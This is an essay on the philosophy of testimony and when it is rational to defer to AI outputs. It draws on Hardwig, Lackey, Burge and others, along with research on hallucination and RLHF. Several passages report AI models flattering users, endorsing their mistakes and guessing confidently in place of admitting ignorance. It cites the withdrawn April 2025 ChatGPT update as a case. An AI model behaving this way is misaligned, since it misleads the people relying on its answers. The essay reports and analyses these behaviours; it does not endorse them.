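# Deferring to AI testimony: when it is rational, and how societies can keep the skill to check it

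## Depending on what others say, and how AI systems come to make claims

Most of what anyone knows depends on what other people have told them. People learn their date of birth from their parents, the age of the Earth from teachers and books, and the state of their arteries from a doctor. The philosophy of testimony, a branch of the theory of knowledge, studies when it is reasonable to believe something because someone said it.

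A growing share of what people take in this way now comes from language models, systems that produce text in reply to a question or an instruction. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026), a company notice about its advertising business. The notice describes people using ChatGPT to frame decisions and compare alternatives. Marchal, Chan and colleagues report in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that language models rival search engines for questions that call for synthesis. They also cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles, so even people who never open a chatbot probably read machine-written claims.

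### Epistemic dependence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

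Hardwig thinks it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. Person A has good reasons to believe a proposition p, because A ran the study or worked through the proof. Person B has none of that evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. According to Hardwig, that is enough to make B's belief in p rational. It can be enough even if B could never carry out the inquiry, could not judge A's evidence, and perhaps could not understand it.

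Suppose B believes p because an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B's reason is not evidence for p, since the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has those reasons, and since a chain of people citing other people has to end with someone who looked into the matter. One can object that an expert's opinion obviously is evidence, in the ordinary sense that it should make B more confident. Hardwig anticipates this and says that most of the argument holds if one grants only that B's reasons depend on A's. This weaker claim is also more useful. If A had no evidence for p, B's belief has no basis in the subject itself, however sensible B was in forming it.

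The main argument for calling B rational is that denying it has absurd consequences. Most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. The argument seems right, but it shows only that some reliance on experts must be rational, without identifying which.

Hardwig grants that people can escape dependence on some experts by reading up on a subject and deciding independently, but someone who tried this on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than before. Checking one expert by asking another doesn't restore independence either, since it adds another expert to depend on. Hardwig does allow a layperson to refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert may have a stake in the answer, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can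 test the argument itself and so have less need to worry about the motives of the person making it. Where the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief if possible.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 observed events involving short-lived particles called charmed particles. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places divided up the analysis of more than two million pictures. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or in such cases only the community as a whole knows it.

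### Truth, rational belief and action

Testimony here means a statement offered as information, which a hearer may believe because it was said. Deference is believing a claim because a source made it, without settling the question oneself. Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, rather than a guess that might happen to be true, and it comes in degrees. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think a source reliable or only needs to have no reason to doubt it.

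Reliability is a source's tendency to get things right on questions of a given kind, and it can vary from one kind to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends who are very reliable about which music they like but much less reliable about politics. Calibration is the match between a source's stated confidence and how often it is actually right. When a calibrated source is 80% confident in its claims, about 80% of them are true. A source that is right only half the time can still be well calibrated if it states 50% confidence.

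A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The encyclopedia illustrates it with a story from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. An eye doctor tells a patient that the drops she has just had will make her vision unreliable for three hours. Unusually, the drops have no such effect on her. She ignores the warning, walks outside and sees a badger in the car park. Her belief that there is a badger is true, but it is not justified, because the doctor's warning gave her reason to distrust her eyes and she had no evidence against it.

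Hardwig accepts that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something false, because a careful search for an expert sometimes leads to a fraud, and because the best experts of the day are sometimes wrong. So the fact that an AI system made a mistake does not by itself show that its user was foolish to believe it.

A person can be right to believe a claim and still be reckless to act on it without checking, because the decision to act also depends on the stakes. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being wrong, acting on a wrong answer causes a loss L, and a check that would catch the error takes time and effort worth c. Checking is worthwhile when q × L is greater than c. If the source is 98% reliable and L is 1,000 times c, skipping the check leads to an average loss of 20c.

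### How a language model comes to produce a claim

Human experts usually base their claims on inquiry, whereas a language model's claims result from training in several stages, only some of which reward accuracy.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the training data of its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The model becomes good at assigning probabilities to pieces of text, and it generates new text by picking likely continuations. This favours truth only indirectly. A model that predicts text well will mostly be correct about things that follow a recurring pattern, such as spelling. The birthdays of obscure people follow no such pattern, so the right date is hard to predict even though the model can easily produce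 something that looks like a birthday.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. Suppose a model is used to sort statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The paper proves that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it sorts wrongly. The approximation is close when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which the paper argues is normal after pretraining. Calibration here refers to the model's internal probabilities, and it does not guarantee that an "I'm fairly sure" in the output is reliable. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to invent at least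 a fifth of birthdays, even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model could avoid all such errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be useless as a model of language.

Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Developers first tune the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Correctness and popularity go into the same score, so the model's behavior depends heavily on their relative weights.

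Training for popularity usually starts with people comparing two responses and choosing the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how it affects sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward responses. A slight preference in the ratings can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. If a model initially endorses a user's mistake half the time, and endorsing it earns 0.5 more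 reward than correcting it, the trained model will endorse it about 62% of the time with β at 1 and about 88% with β at 4.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer responses that endorse a user's mistake. They added a mistake to factual questions, generated 64 responses endorsing it and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Endorsements got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and corrections did on the rest. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made endorsement more common on the prompts where it had the higher average reward, and rarer on the others.

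Newer evidence from Meta is also evidence against the simple view that raters want flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded the responses in three large sets of human choices. Raters chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. This tilt was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. But it varied widely when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, from 23.4 points in one dataset to slightly negative in another. The researchers also found that how people use a finished model can increase inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by about 7 points.

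These results are compatible because a preference that is weak on average can still be strong for particular kinds of question, where training amplifies it. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well before launch, as one would expect if the problem was that people liked the answers too much.

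Other rewards depend on whether a program can verify the result, not on whether people like it. Unit tests, for example, run a piece of code to see whether it works, and a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof. Training on such tasks favours truth much more directly, and Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward of this sort still favours wrong answers, the fault is in how someone specified the check. But grading answers only as right or wrong also encourages a model to bluff when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance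 of being right was above 50%.

Many systems can also search the web, read documents or run calculations before answering. A calculation is about as reliable as the program that runs it. A search involves Hardwig's chain again, because the model passes on what a web page asserts, and that page may rest on another page or on another model. Search helps a great deal when someone has written the fact down correctly where the system can find it. When the search finds nothing conclusive, the incentive to guess remains.

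Developers have been reducing both kinds of fault. The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which showed a hallucination (confident falsehood) rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%. Anthropic described hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more of its responses were too discouraging or moralising. An overall rate like 4.2% is an average over the questions the testers chose, but a user needs to know how the system does on the kind of question they are asking.

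### Three cases

How much this matters to a user depends on what they can do about a doubtful answer. Three cases show the range.

A patient asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact. The answer is probably in the training text or a search away, and a pharmacist can check it in minutes against references that don't depend on the chatbot. The patient can't judge the pharmacology but doesn't need to. The stakes may be high and checking takes little effort, so by the calculation above the patient should usually check, even if it would be rational to believe the chatbot.

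An AI system gives a mathematician a long proof that few people could follow, and those few might need months. But if the proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and the check doesn't depend on a human rater's taste. The mathematician may then have excellent grounds for believing the theorem without understanding much about why it is true.

A minister receives an AI forecast of what a policy will do over the next twenty years. By the time anyone can compare it with the results, the minister will probably have left office and the model will be long out of use. The model's developers also could not have rewarded it in training for getting this forecast right. At best they could score it on other forecasts, mostly shorter ones, whose outcomes were already known, and beyond that they would have to rely on whether its reasoning looked good to a rater. The minister can still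 ask advisers to look for mistakes in the forecast's assumptions, but this works only if the advisers know enough about forecasting to find them.

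## Whether an AI system's output counts as testimony

When a patient asks a pharmacist whether two drugs interact and believes the answer, the patient is relying on testimony. If a chatbot gives the same answer, many philosophers would say the patient is relying on something else. Defining testimony as a statement offered as information leaves the question open, because the dispute is about whether a machine can offer anything.

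The usual argument against counting an AI system's output as testimony is that a speaker who testifies must intend to inform someone, or at least take responsibility for the truth of the claim, while AI systems have no intentions and cannot be held responsible for anything. On this view, whatever entitles people to believe one another's testimony does not automatically entitle them to believe an AI system's output.

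### Intention and answerability

Intention is the easier requirement to give up. Readers learn about Sylvia Plath's life from her posthumously published diaries, though she did not write them to inform those readers. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, takes this example from Jennifer Lackey. Lackey counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, or if others reasonably take it to convey that information. A chatbot's answers seem to meet the second condition. But Lackey also holds that testimony comes only from persons, because other sources lack intentions, desires and motives.

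Answerability is harder to do without. Sanford Goldberg, whom Freiman also discusses, thinks a testifier must be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent. If a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) reports a more detailed test from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn. Hearers must keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A language model could meet the first two conditions, since developers can train it on users' complaints. Butlin and Viebahn deny that it meets the third, although a loss of credibility may well be bad for the company that sells the model.

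The premise that AI systems have no intentions is also open to dispute. In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) accepts it as a reasonable presumption but notes that some philosophers think even present systems may have mental states.

Richard Moran and other defenders of the assurance view think that a speaker's guarantee is part of what justifies a hearer's belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this view, a friend who tells you that the ice cream shop is open is inviting you to trust them that it is, which differs from giving you evidence. A fingerprint in the shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it, but nobody can give an assurance by accident. If a chatbot has no intentions, it gives no assurances, and its users need some other justification for believing what it says.

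Lackey objects that assurances seem to make no difference. Suppose Evelyn, who has the same background information as you and is just as good a judge of what people say, overhears your friend. Your friend assured you and not her, yet her belief seems as well justified as yours. The view also makes learning from others too demanding, because the hearer has to recognise the speaker's intentions about the hearer's own beliefs. Most children cannot do this until they are five or six, but they learn from their parents long before that.

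A chatbot user is in much the same position as Evelyn, who overhears a friend and receives no assurance herself. But the friend is talking to someone who could complain later, which may be part of why the friend is careful. So although the example shows that a hearer can do without a personal guarantee, answerability may still make what people say more reliable.

### Fake testimony and the testimony gap

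For Elizabeth Fricker, the standard case of testimony is one person telling another something face to face. In *Real and Fake Testimony*, a talk given at Oxford, Fricker (2023) treated letters, broadcasts, newspapers and anonymous web pages as extensions of this case because they all originate with human beings. She calls what Siri, satnav voices and ChatGPT produce fake testimony, because these systems achieve the effect their makers want by mimicking an intentional act of communication when none takes place.

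Fricker then asked whether this difference in kind also affects how such speech can spread information. Her example, from earlier work that Freiman quotes, was an automated announcement of train times. A passenger who learns that a machine made the announcement has no less reason to believe it. So "fake" describes the act of speaking and doesn't imply that the information is bad. This is easy to accept for trains, since a railway company maintains the timetable used for the announcements, but nobody maintains a list of the sentences that ChatGPT may produce.

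Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it. They begin with the widely held view that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they add that asserting something is an action for which the speaker takes responsibility. Anyone who asserts that an object consists wholly of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and owes other people a defence of the claim. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, does not grasp what the words commit a speaker to. If assertion requires responsibility and machines cannot bear it, machines cannot assert anything.

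That last step seems too strong, given Brandom's own example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. Brandom says the squawk is not a claim, because the parrot doesn't grasp what follows from something's being red. But he allows a listener to infer from it that something red is nearby, as one could from a photocell. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks. If so, a reliable output is evidence for anyone who knows it is reliable, whether or not someone has vouched for it. They could reply that such a listener has taken responsibility for relying on the machine, as they say of people who observe a machine's outputs over time. But then a user who privately tracks how often the machine is right has done all the vouching required, and Sparrow and Flenady are claiming only that someone must have grounds for thinking the machine reliable, which is correct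 but much less surprising.

Another difference from the parrot is that language models can usually say what follows from something being red. Sparrow and Flenady reply that having a concept may require acting on it, and that ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light. Driverless cars, which they mention elsewhere, do stop at red lights, but nobody can sensibly blame a car that fails to. Their case therefore has to rest on responsibility alone.

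Their account of vouching is more useful than the argument that leads to it. A designer, manufacturer or regulator can vouch for a machine. They usually need a way to tell whether it works properly, but they don't have to explain how it works. Long observation may be enough, if relevant peers recognise the observer's judgment as sound. When someone challenges a claim, "the machine said so" may excuse the person who passed it on, but it does not support the claim. The community can also decide later that it was wrong to let people rely on the machine, much as judges can revise earlier decisions.

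Sparrow and Flenady suggest that people overlook the testimony gap because someone has already vouched for almost every machine they use. That is less true of chatbots, because a developer that publishes an average error rate has vouched for the average but hardly for an answer about two particular drugs.

### Learning from a speaker who does not know

Lackey holds that people learn from what speakers say, whatever the speakers believe. Her best-known example is Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but, because of her religion, does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She teaches it to her class anyway, and the children believe her. Stella does not know it, since knowing something requires believing it. Yet her pupils seem to come to know it, as they would from a teacher who accepted evolution. If they do, this refutes the transmission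 view, which says that a hearer can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker already has it.

One can reply that biologists know how humans evolved and that Stella merely relays their knowledge. The same reply would apply to a chatbot's answer about a known drug interaction, but not to a theorem that an AI system was the first to prove.

A better comparison for that is Lackey's story of a patient who sees a badger in a car park but doesn't know it was there, because her eye doctor has mistakenly warned her not to trust her sight. She later tells her friend Fred about the badger. Fred has never heard of the warning and has good reason to think her reliable. Lackey argues that he comes to know the badger was there, even though no one earlier in the chain knew it. The patient's eyes worked, and her statement matched what she saw. Similarly, an AI system's process might be reliable even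 though nothing in it amounts to knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some versions of the transmission view may survive these cases, so the point is not settled.

Lackey restricts testimony to persons, so a chatbot is still not a testifier by her standards. Her argument removes only the requirement that a source believe or know what it conveys. Stella's statements are reliable because they follow good textbooks, and a language model's statements need some similar basis for being reliable.

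### Names for what machines produce

Some philosophers have responded with new categories. Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman called certain machine statements quasi-testimony. According to the definition that Álvarez and Espinosa quote, people must have designed the machine so that its output seems much like testimony, and the output must follow a norm that resembles or borrows from the norm for human testimony in that setting. An airport announcement fits this definition well. Travellers expect it to be right because it is supposed to be, and not just because earlier announcements were right.

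Álvarez and Espinosa doubt that generative AI fits this account. People decide what a recorded announcement will say, but nobody can predict exactly what a language model will produce, so they conclude that its outputs are not subject to the norm in the required way. This seems slightly too strong, since developers train models to avoid false answers. However, that training affects how often a model is wrong over many questions and doesn't guarantee that a particular sentence is true.

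In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) later proposed a different category, "technology-based beliefs", which come from a non-human source and have a claim in ordinary language as their content. Freiman contrasts two familiar kinds of belief. Instrument-based beliefs come from readings such as a fuel gauge's, and philosophers assess them by asking whether the gauge and the reader's eyes work properly. That assessment doesn't cover the content of a claim made in words. Testimony-based beliefs do concern such claims, but the usual theories assume a human speaker.

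Freiman's 2024 paper turns this into a definition of AI-testimony, under which a person gains knowledge from a conversational AI if four conditions hold:

- the output states a claim, or one can infer the claim from it;
- an AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved;
- the person experiences it in much the way they would experience a human telling them the same thing;
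- the claim is true.

A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads does not meet the second condition, and neither does a text message from one's brother read aloud by a phone. A sentence about vaccine doses that a virtual assistant builds from World Health Organization data does meet it. Freiman applies the concepts of intention, responsibility and trust only to the people and institutions behind the system.

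These conditions are too weak as a test for knowledge because they do not require the source to be reliable. If a chatbot guesses an obscure person's birthday and happens to be right, its answer can meet all four conditions, but the user has only been lucky. The third condition also makes the classification depend on how the output is presented. The vaccine figure might no longer count as AI-testimony if it were shown as a table, though the reasons for believing it would be the same.

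Bell doubts that new concepts of this kind help much with the questions that matter, such as when to rely on an AI system. The thesis proposes treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers when doing so helps answer a question, provided the two are alike in the respects that affect the answer. This seems the better approach, because a chatbot can resemble a human speaker in one respect and an instrument in another.

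### Thermometer, encyclopedia or expert

Suppose a parent wants to know whether a child's fever is dangerous. The child's temperature causes the reading on a thermometer. The thermometer measures only temperature, but a parent who has compared it with another one knows roughly how far to rely on it. An encyclopedia entry on fever has authors and editors. Every reader gets the same text, so correcting a mistake that one reader reports helps all of them. But the entry contains nothing about this child. A doctor can examine the child, explain the advice, and lose a licence for negligence.

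A chatbot fits its answer to the parent's description and takes follow-up questions, as a doctor would. It draws on written sources, as an encyclopedia does, but no editor sees the answer first. Another parent who words the question differently may get a different answer, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even a profile of the user can make models more likely to agree with that user. So other people's good experiences are a weaker guide to a chatbot than to a thermometer.

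Hardwig argued that laypeople can reasonably trust experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. In 2026 philosophers disputed whether the same holds for AI systems whose workings laypeople cannot follow. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), the philosopher Eloïse Boisseau denies that opacity makes experts and AI systems black boxes that deserve the same blind trust. In a talk at the Collège de France, Boisseau also objected to describing such systems as "issuing diagnoses" or "making decisions".

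Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that an AI system could be an epistemic authority, not that it is an expert. An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than the hearer to get the truth on some subject. They consider Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had already found features of both in the deep learning systems that scientists use. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, thinks instruments that learn blur the boundary between instruments and agents, but does not say they have strong agency.

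Boisseau is right that opacity is no reason to trust anything. When people trust a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow, they do so because doctors have training, colleagues and licences, and a fraud's reasoning can be just as hard to follow. But this doesn't refute Majszak and Sartori's point, because a system could be worth deferring to on other grounds.

A related dispute about science concerns what those grounds might be. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, argues that scientists can trust only agents who take responsibility for their choices. With an opaque neural network, there may be nobody who understands everything it learned in training and could answer for it. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the structures of proteins, as a counterexample. Scientists can rely on it without anyone fully understanding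 it, as long as trustworthy researchers have properly tested its reliability. This seems a good answer for proteins, because laboratories can also determine their structures by experiment, but the minister with the twenty-year forecast has no comparable test.

### What the classification changes

Whether AI output counts as testimony matters most for deciding who is responsible for a mistake. A pharmacist who repeats a chatbot's answer to a patient takes responsibility for the claim. If the patient reads the answer directly, responsibility may be spread across the developer, the company offering the service and the patient. Freiman treats this as a case of the "problem of many hands". Sparrow and Flenady warn against solving it by blaming whoever is nearest, since that person may have had no means of checking the output. They also point out that putting a human at the end of the process can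 change very little. If an AI system lists targets and soldiers attack them as a matter of routine, letting the system decide is as troubling as letting it fire the weapons.

On the account of trust that Annette Baier made standard, a machine that gives misleading answers also doesn't betray its users, because an object can only disappoint the people who rely on it. On this account, users who got flattering answers from ChatGPT in April 2025 could reasonably resent OpenAI for the rewards it chose in training, but not the model itself.

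Whether AI output counts as testimony has some bearing on what to believe. According to Paul Faulkner, whose theory Álvarez and Espinosa describe, people who trust a speaker expect their dependence to give the speaker a reason to be honest. A patient's worry, for example, gives a pharmacist a reason to take care. It affects a chatbot's answer only if training has made careful answers to worried people more likely. Bernard Williams thought a machine could not be insincere, so any mismatch between its internal state and its statement would be a breakdown. But a sycophantic answer isn't a lie, and it isn't a breakdown either if training rewarded it, so a machine's inability to lie gives users little reassurance.

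Whether a patient can learn from a chatbot that two drugs interact should not depend on whether we call its answer testimony or an instrument reading, because the words, their causes and the patient's reasons are the same either way. Yet if the chatbot knows nothing, the transmission view rules out learning from the answer as testimony but not as an instrument reading, since nobody thinks a thermometer has to know the temperature. This is a further reason to side with Lackey against the transmission view.

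Several conditions for rational belief apply whether or not an AI system's output counts as testimony. A user who asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact can't know that they do from its answer unless the chatbot is reliable on such questions. An unanswered reason for doubt, such as a pharmacist's disagreement, takes away the user's justification for believing the answer. The user must also be willing to change their mind in response to such reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Lackey's example of Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him but doesn't know it, because no amount of contrary evidence would have changed his mind. Someone who would believe a chatbot no matter what also lacks knowledge, even when the chatbot is right. Whether the stakes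 justify checking an answer doesn't depend on whether it counts as testimony either.

Whether AI output counts as testimony may, however, affect where the burden of proof lies. Anti-reductionists think a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt, and Thomas Reid defended this view partly by arguing that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth. That argument does not obviously apply to language models. Ernest Sosa, whose account of instruments Freiman discusses, holds that people may trust their senses by default but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they gain by using it and finding it accurate. If AI systems are like instruments in this respect, even an anti-reductionist may need positive reasons before believing them.

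## Whether trust in AI needs positive reasons

A person who asks a chatbot about two drugs may have no particular reason to trust the answer and no particular reason to doubt it. Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about whether such a person may believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states each view as a principle. The reductionist one, Positive Reasons, sets two conditions for justified belief in a speaker's word. Each is necessary, and together they are enough:

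- the hearer has positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony reliable, and those reasons do not themselves rest, in the end, on testimony;
- the hearer has no unanswered defeater that suggests the testimony is false or probably false.

Under the anti-reductionist principle, Presumptive Right, the second condition is enough. Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that the hearer must watch for defeaters.

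### Hume's appeal to experience

The classic argument that trust in testimony needs positive reasons comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. Hume held that we can't learn by thought alone that two things go together. We have to observe the connection, and this includes the connection between reports and facts. People believe witnesses because they have found that the facts usually match what witnesses report. Hume granted that people tend to tell the truth, remember things fairly well and feel ashamed when caught lying. But he argued that we know this only from experience, and that without that experience we would have no confidence in testimony.

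Trust in a particular kind of report should therefore depend on how well it has matched a particular kind of fact. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other justify only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one justify a fairly strong one. Surprising claims also need better support than ordinary ones. Hume gives the example of an Indian prince who had never encountered frost and refused to believe the first accounts of it. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, even though he was wrong. Someone who doubts a true but astonishing claim from an AI system may be reasoning equally well.

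Later reductionists disagree about what the record has to show. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists want evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. If a friend says he has a puppy, a local reductionist asks whether he usually tells the truth about pets, which a few visits to his home could establish. Elizabeth Fricker objects to the global version because testimony covers subjects too different to share one level of reliability. Her objection is at least as strong for AI. A model that spells almost perfectly but makes up birthdays has no single accuracy rate that would help a user decide what to believe, so the local version is the one to take seriously.

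### Circularity, children and strangers

C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody could collect the evidence that global reductionism requires. To find out whether Alice's statements are true, a hearer may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly whether Bill is reliable. Eventually the hearer either comes back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or keeps asking new people forever. The only alternative is to check a large sample of claims in person, across subjects such as history and medicine, and nobody has the time. So if global reductionism were true, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything they heard.

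Local reductionism requires less, but it still seems to require too much of some hearers. Three-year-olds plainly learn from what their parents tell them, but they have not checked enough of it to have evidence that their parents are reliable. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger, but seems justified in believing the answer. Tim Kenyon replies that the traveller can draw on the context. For instance, people on a street usually know what is near it and rarely gain anything by misleading visitors. That seems right about travellers, but it does little to explain how three-year-olds can learn from their parents.

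Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that the demand for evidence has to stop somewhere. Derek Brookes explains why in an introduction to Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense*. Nobody can show that their senses are reliable without using them to gather the evidence. Descartes hoped to avoid this problem by proving that a good God exists, but a proof relies on reasoning. If people may trust reasoning before showing that it is reliable, it is hard to see why they may not trust their senses too. Reid took the same view of testimony. He thought that God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when to distrust a speaker.

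Critics reply that Presumptive Right permits gullibility. It would let a reader believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing counts against the blogger. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook that seems to report, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. Whoever finds it has no reason to doubt the report but none to accept it either, and believing it seems irrational. A chatbot's first users were in a slightly similar position, since they were reading familiar words from an unfamiliar source.

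### Whether the presumption extends to AI

Reid based the presumption of trust on people's natural disposition to tell the truth. Pretraining gives a language model only a disposition to write likely text. In *The Philosophy of Reid*, a selection from his works, Reid also calls words artificial signs of our thoughts, whose meaning depends on human agreement. A chatbot uses the same words, but they can't be signs of its thoughts if it has none.

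Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to, and that this is a kind of respect that deserves respect in return. Almotahari concludes that language models are not cooperative speakers, because we do not owe them that respect. People unsure about the moral status of AI systems may reject that premise. In any case, a presumption of truth does not obviously require caring, because a source that reliably stated truths without caring would serve a hearer just as well.

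A second ground for trust is that the speaker has a reputation to lose. A pharmacist who keeps giving wrong answers loses customers' confidence. With a chatbot, the developer has that reputation. Freiman describes the view that people who trust a bridge are trusting those who built and maintain it, and one could trust a chatbot in the same way. But one wrong answer about two drugs barely hurts the developer's reputation unless many people notice errors of that kind. Developers also want to please their users, which can conflict with accuracy, and they face economic pressures that might compromise their honesty. Freiman cites the historian Steven Shapin, who found that scientists in seventeenth-century England accepted the word of gentlemen partly because gentlemen were free of such pressures.

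Sanctions deter liars because liars know they are saying something false and could tell the truth instead. Most of a chatbot's false answers are not lies, and if Sparrow and Flenady are right, nobody can hold a machine to account for them. Courts and regulators can punish developers, but only for errors that come to light. Training, the closest thing to a sanction on the model itself, makes low-rated responses rarer, but it too works only on errors that the grading detects.

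### Burge's rational source

Tyler Burge's defence of the presumption looks more promising for AI because it does not depend on human nature. Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles people to accept whatever they understand and someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument for it:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because only a being that reasons about the world can express such content.
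2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings mostly have true beliefs and reason has the function of presenting truth to others.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

Burge admits that lying can be in a rational person's interest. But he argues that liars set one function of reason against another, and that hearers may presume a speaker isn't doing this unless they have grounds for suspicion. If the argument works, it applies equally to any intelligent speaker, human or not.

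Graham accepts Burge's principle but not his argument for it. First, something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's danger detector does its job if the rabbit flees whenever there is danger, even if most of its alarms are false. Second, much of what people report comes from perception, and Burge later gave up the view that perception is reliable by its nature. Third, asserting is an action, so practical reasons govern it. Reason could have the function of giving a person true beliefs without having the function of passing them on.

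Even the first step is doubtful for language models, because a model trained on the writing of rational people can produce intelligible sentences whether or not it has grounds for them. An invented birthday, for example, is as intelligible as a real one. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) finds two default entitlements in Burge's account, one to rely on one's understanding of a statement and one to rely on the rationality of its source. Chatbot users still have the first, but they need some other basis for relying on the source's rationality. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) objects that Burge's account cannot properly separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. This is a serious problem with chatbots because they write equally intelligible prose on every subject.

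Some AI systems may now reason well enough to count as rational sources, but that doesn't guarantee sincerity. Whether a model's answers match what its reasoning supports depends on what its training rewarded. Training can reward something else, as it did with the April 2025 ChatGPT update that produced flattering answers.

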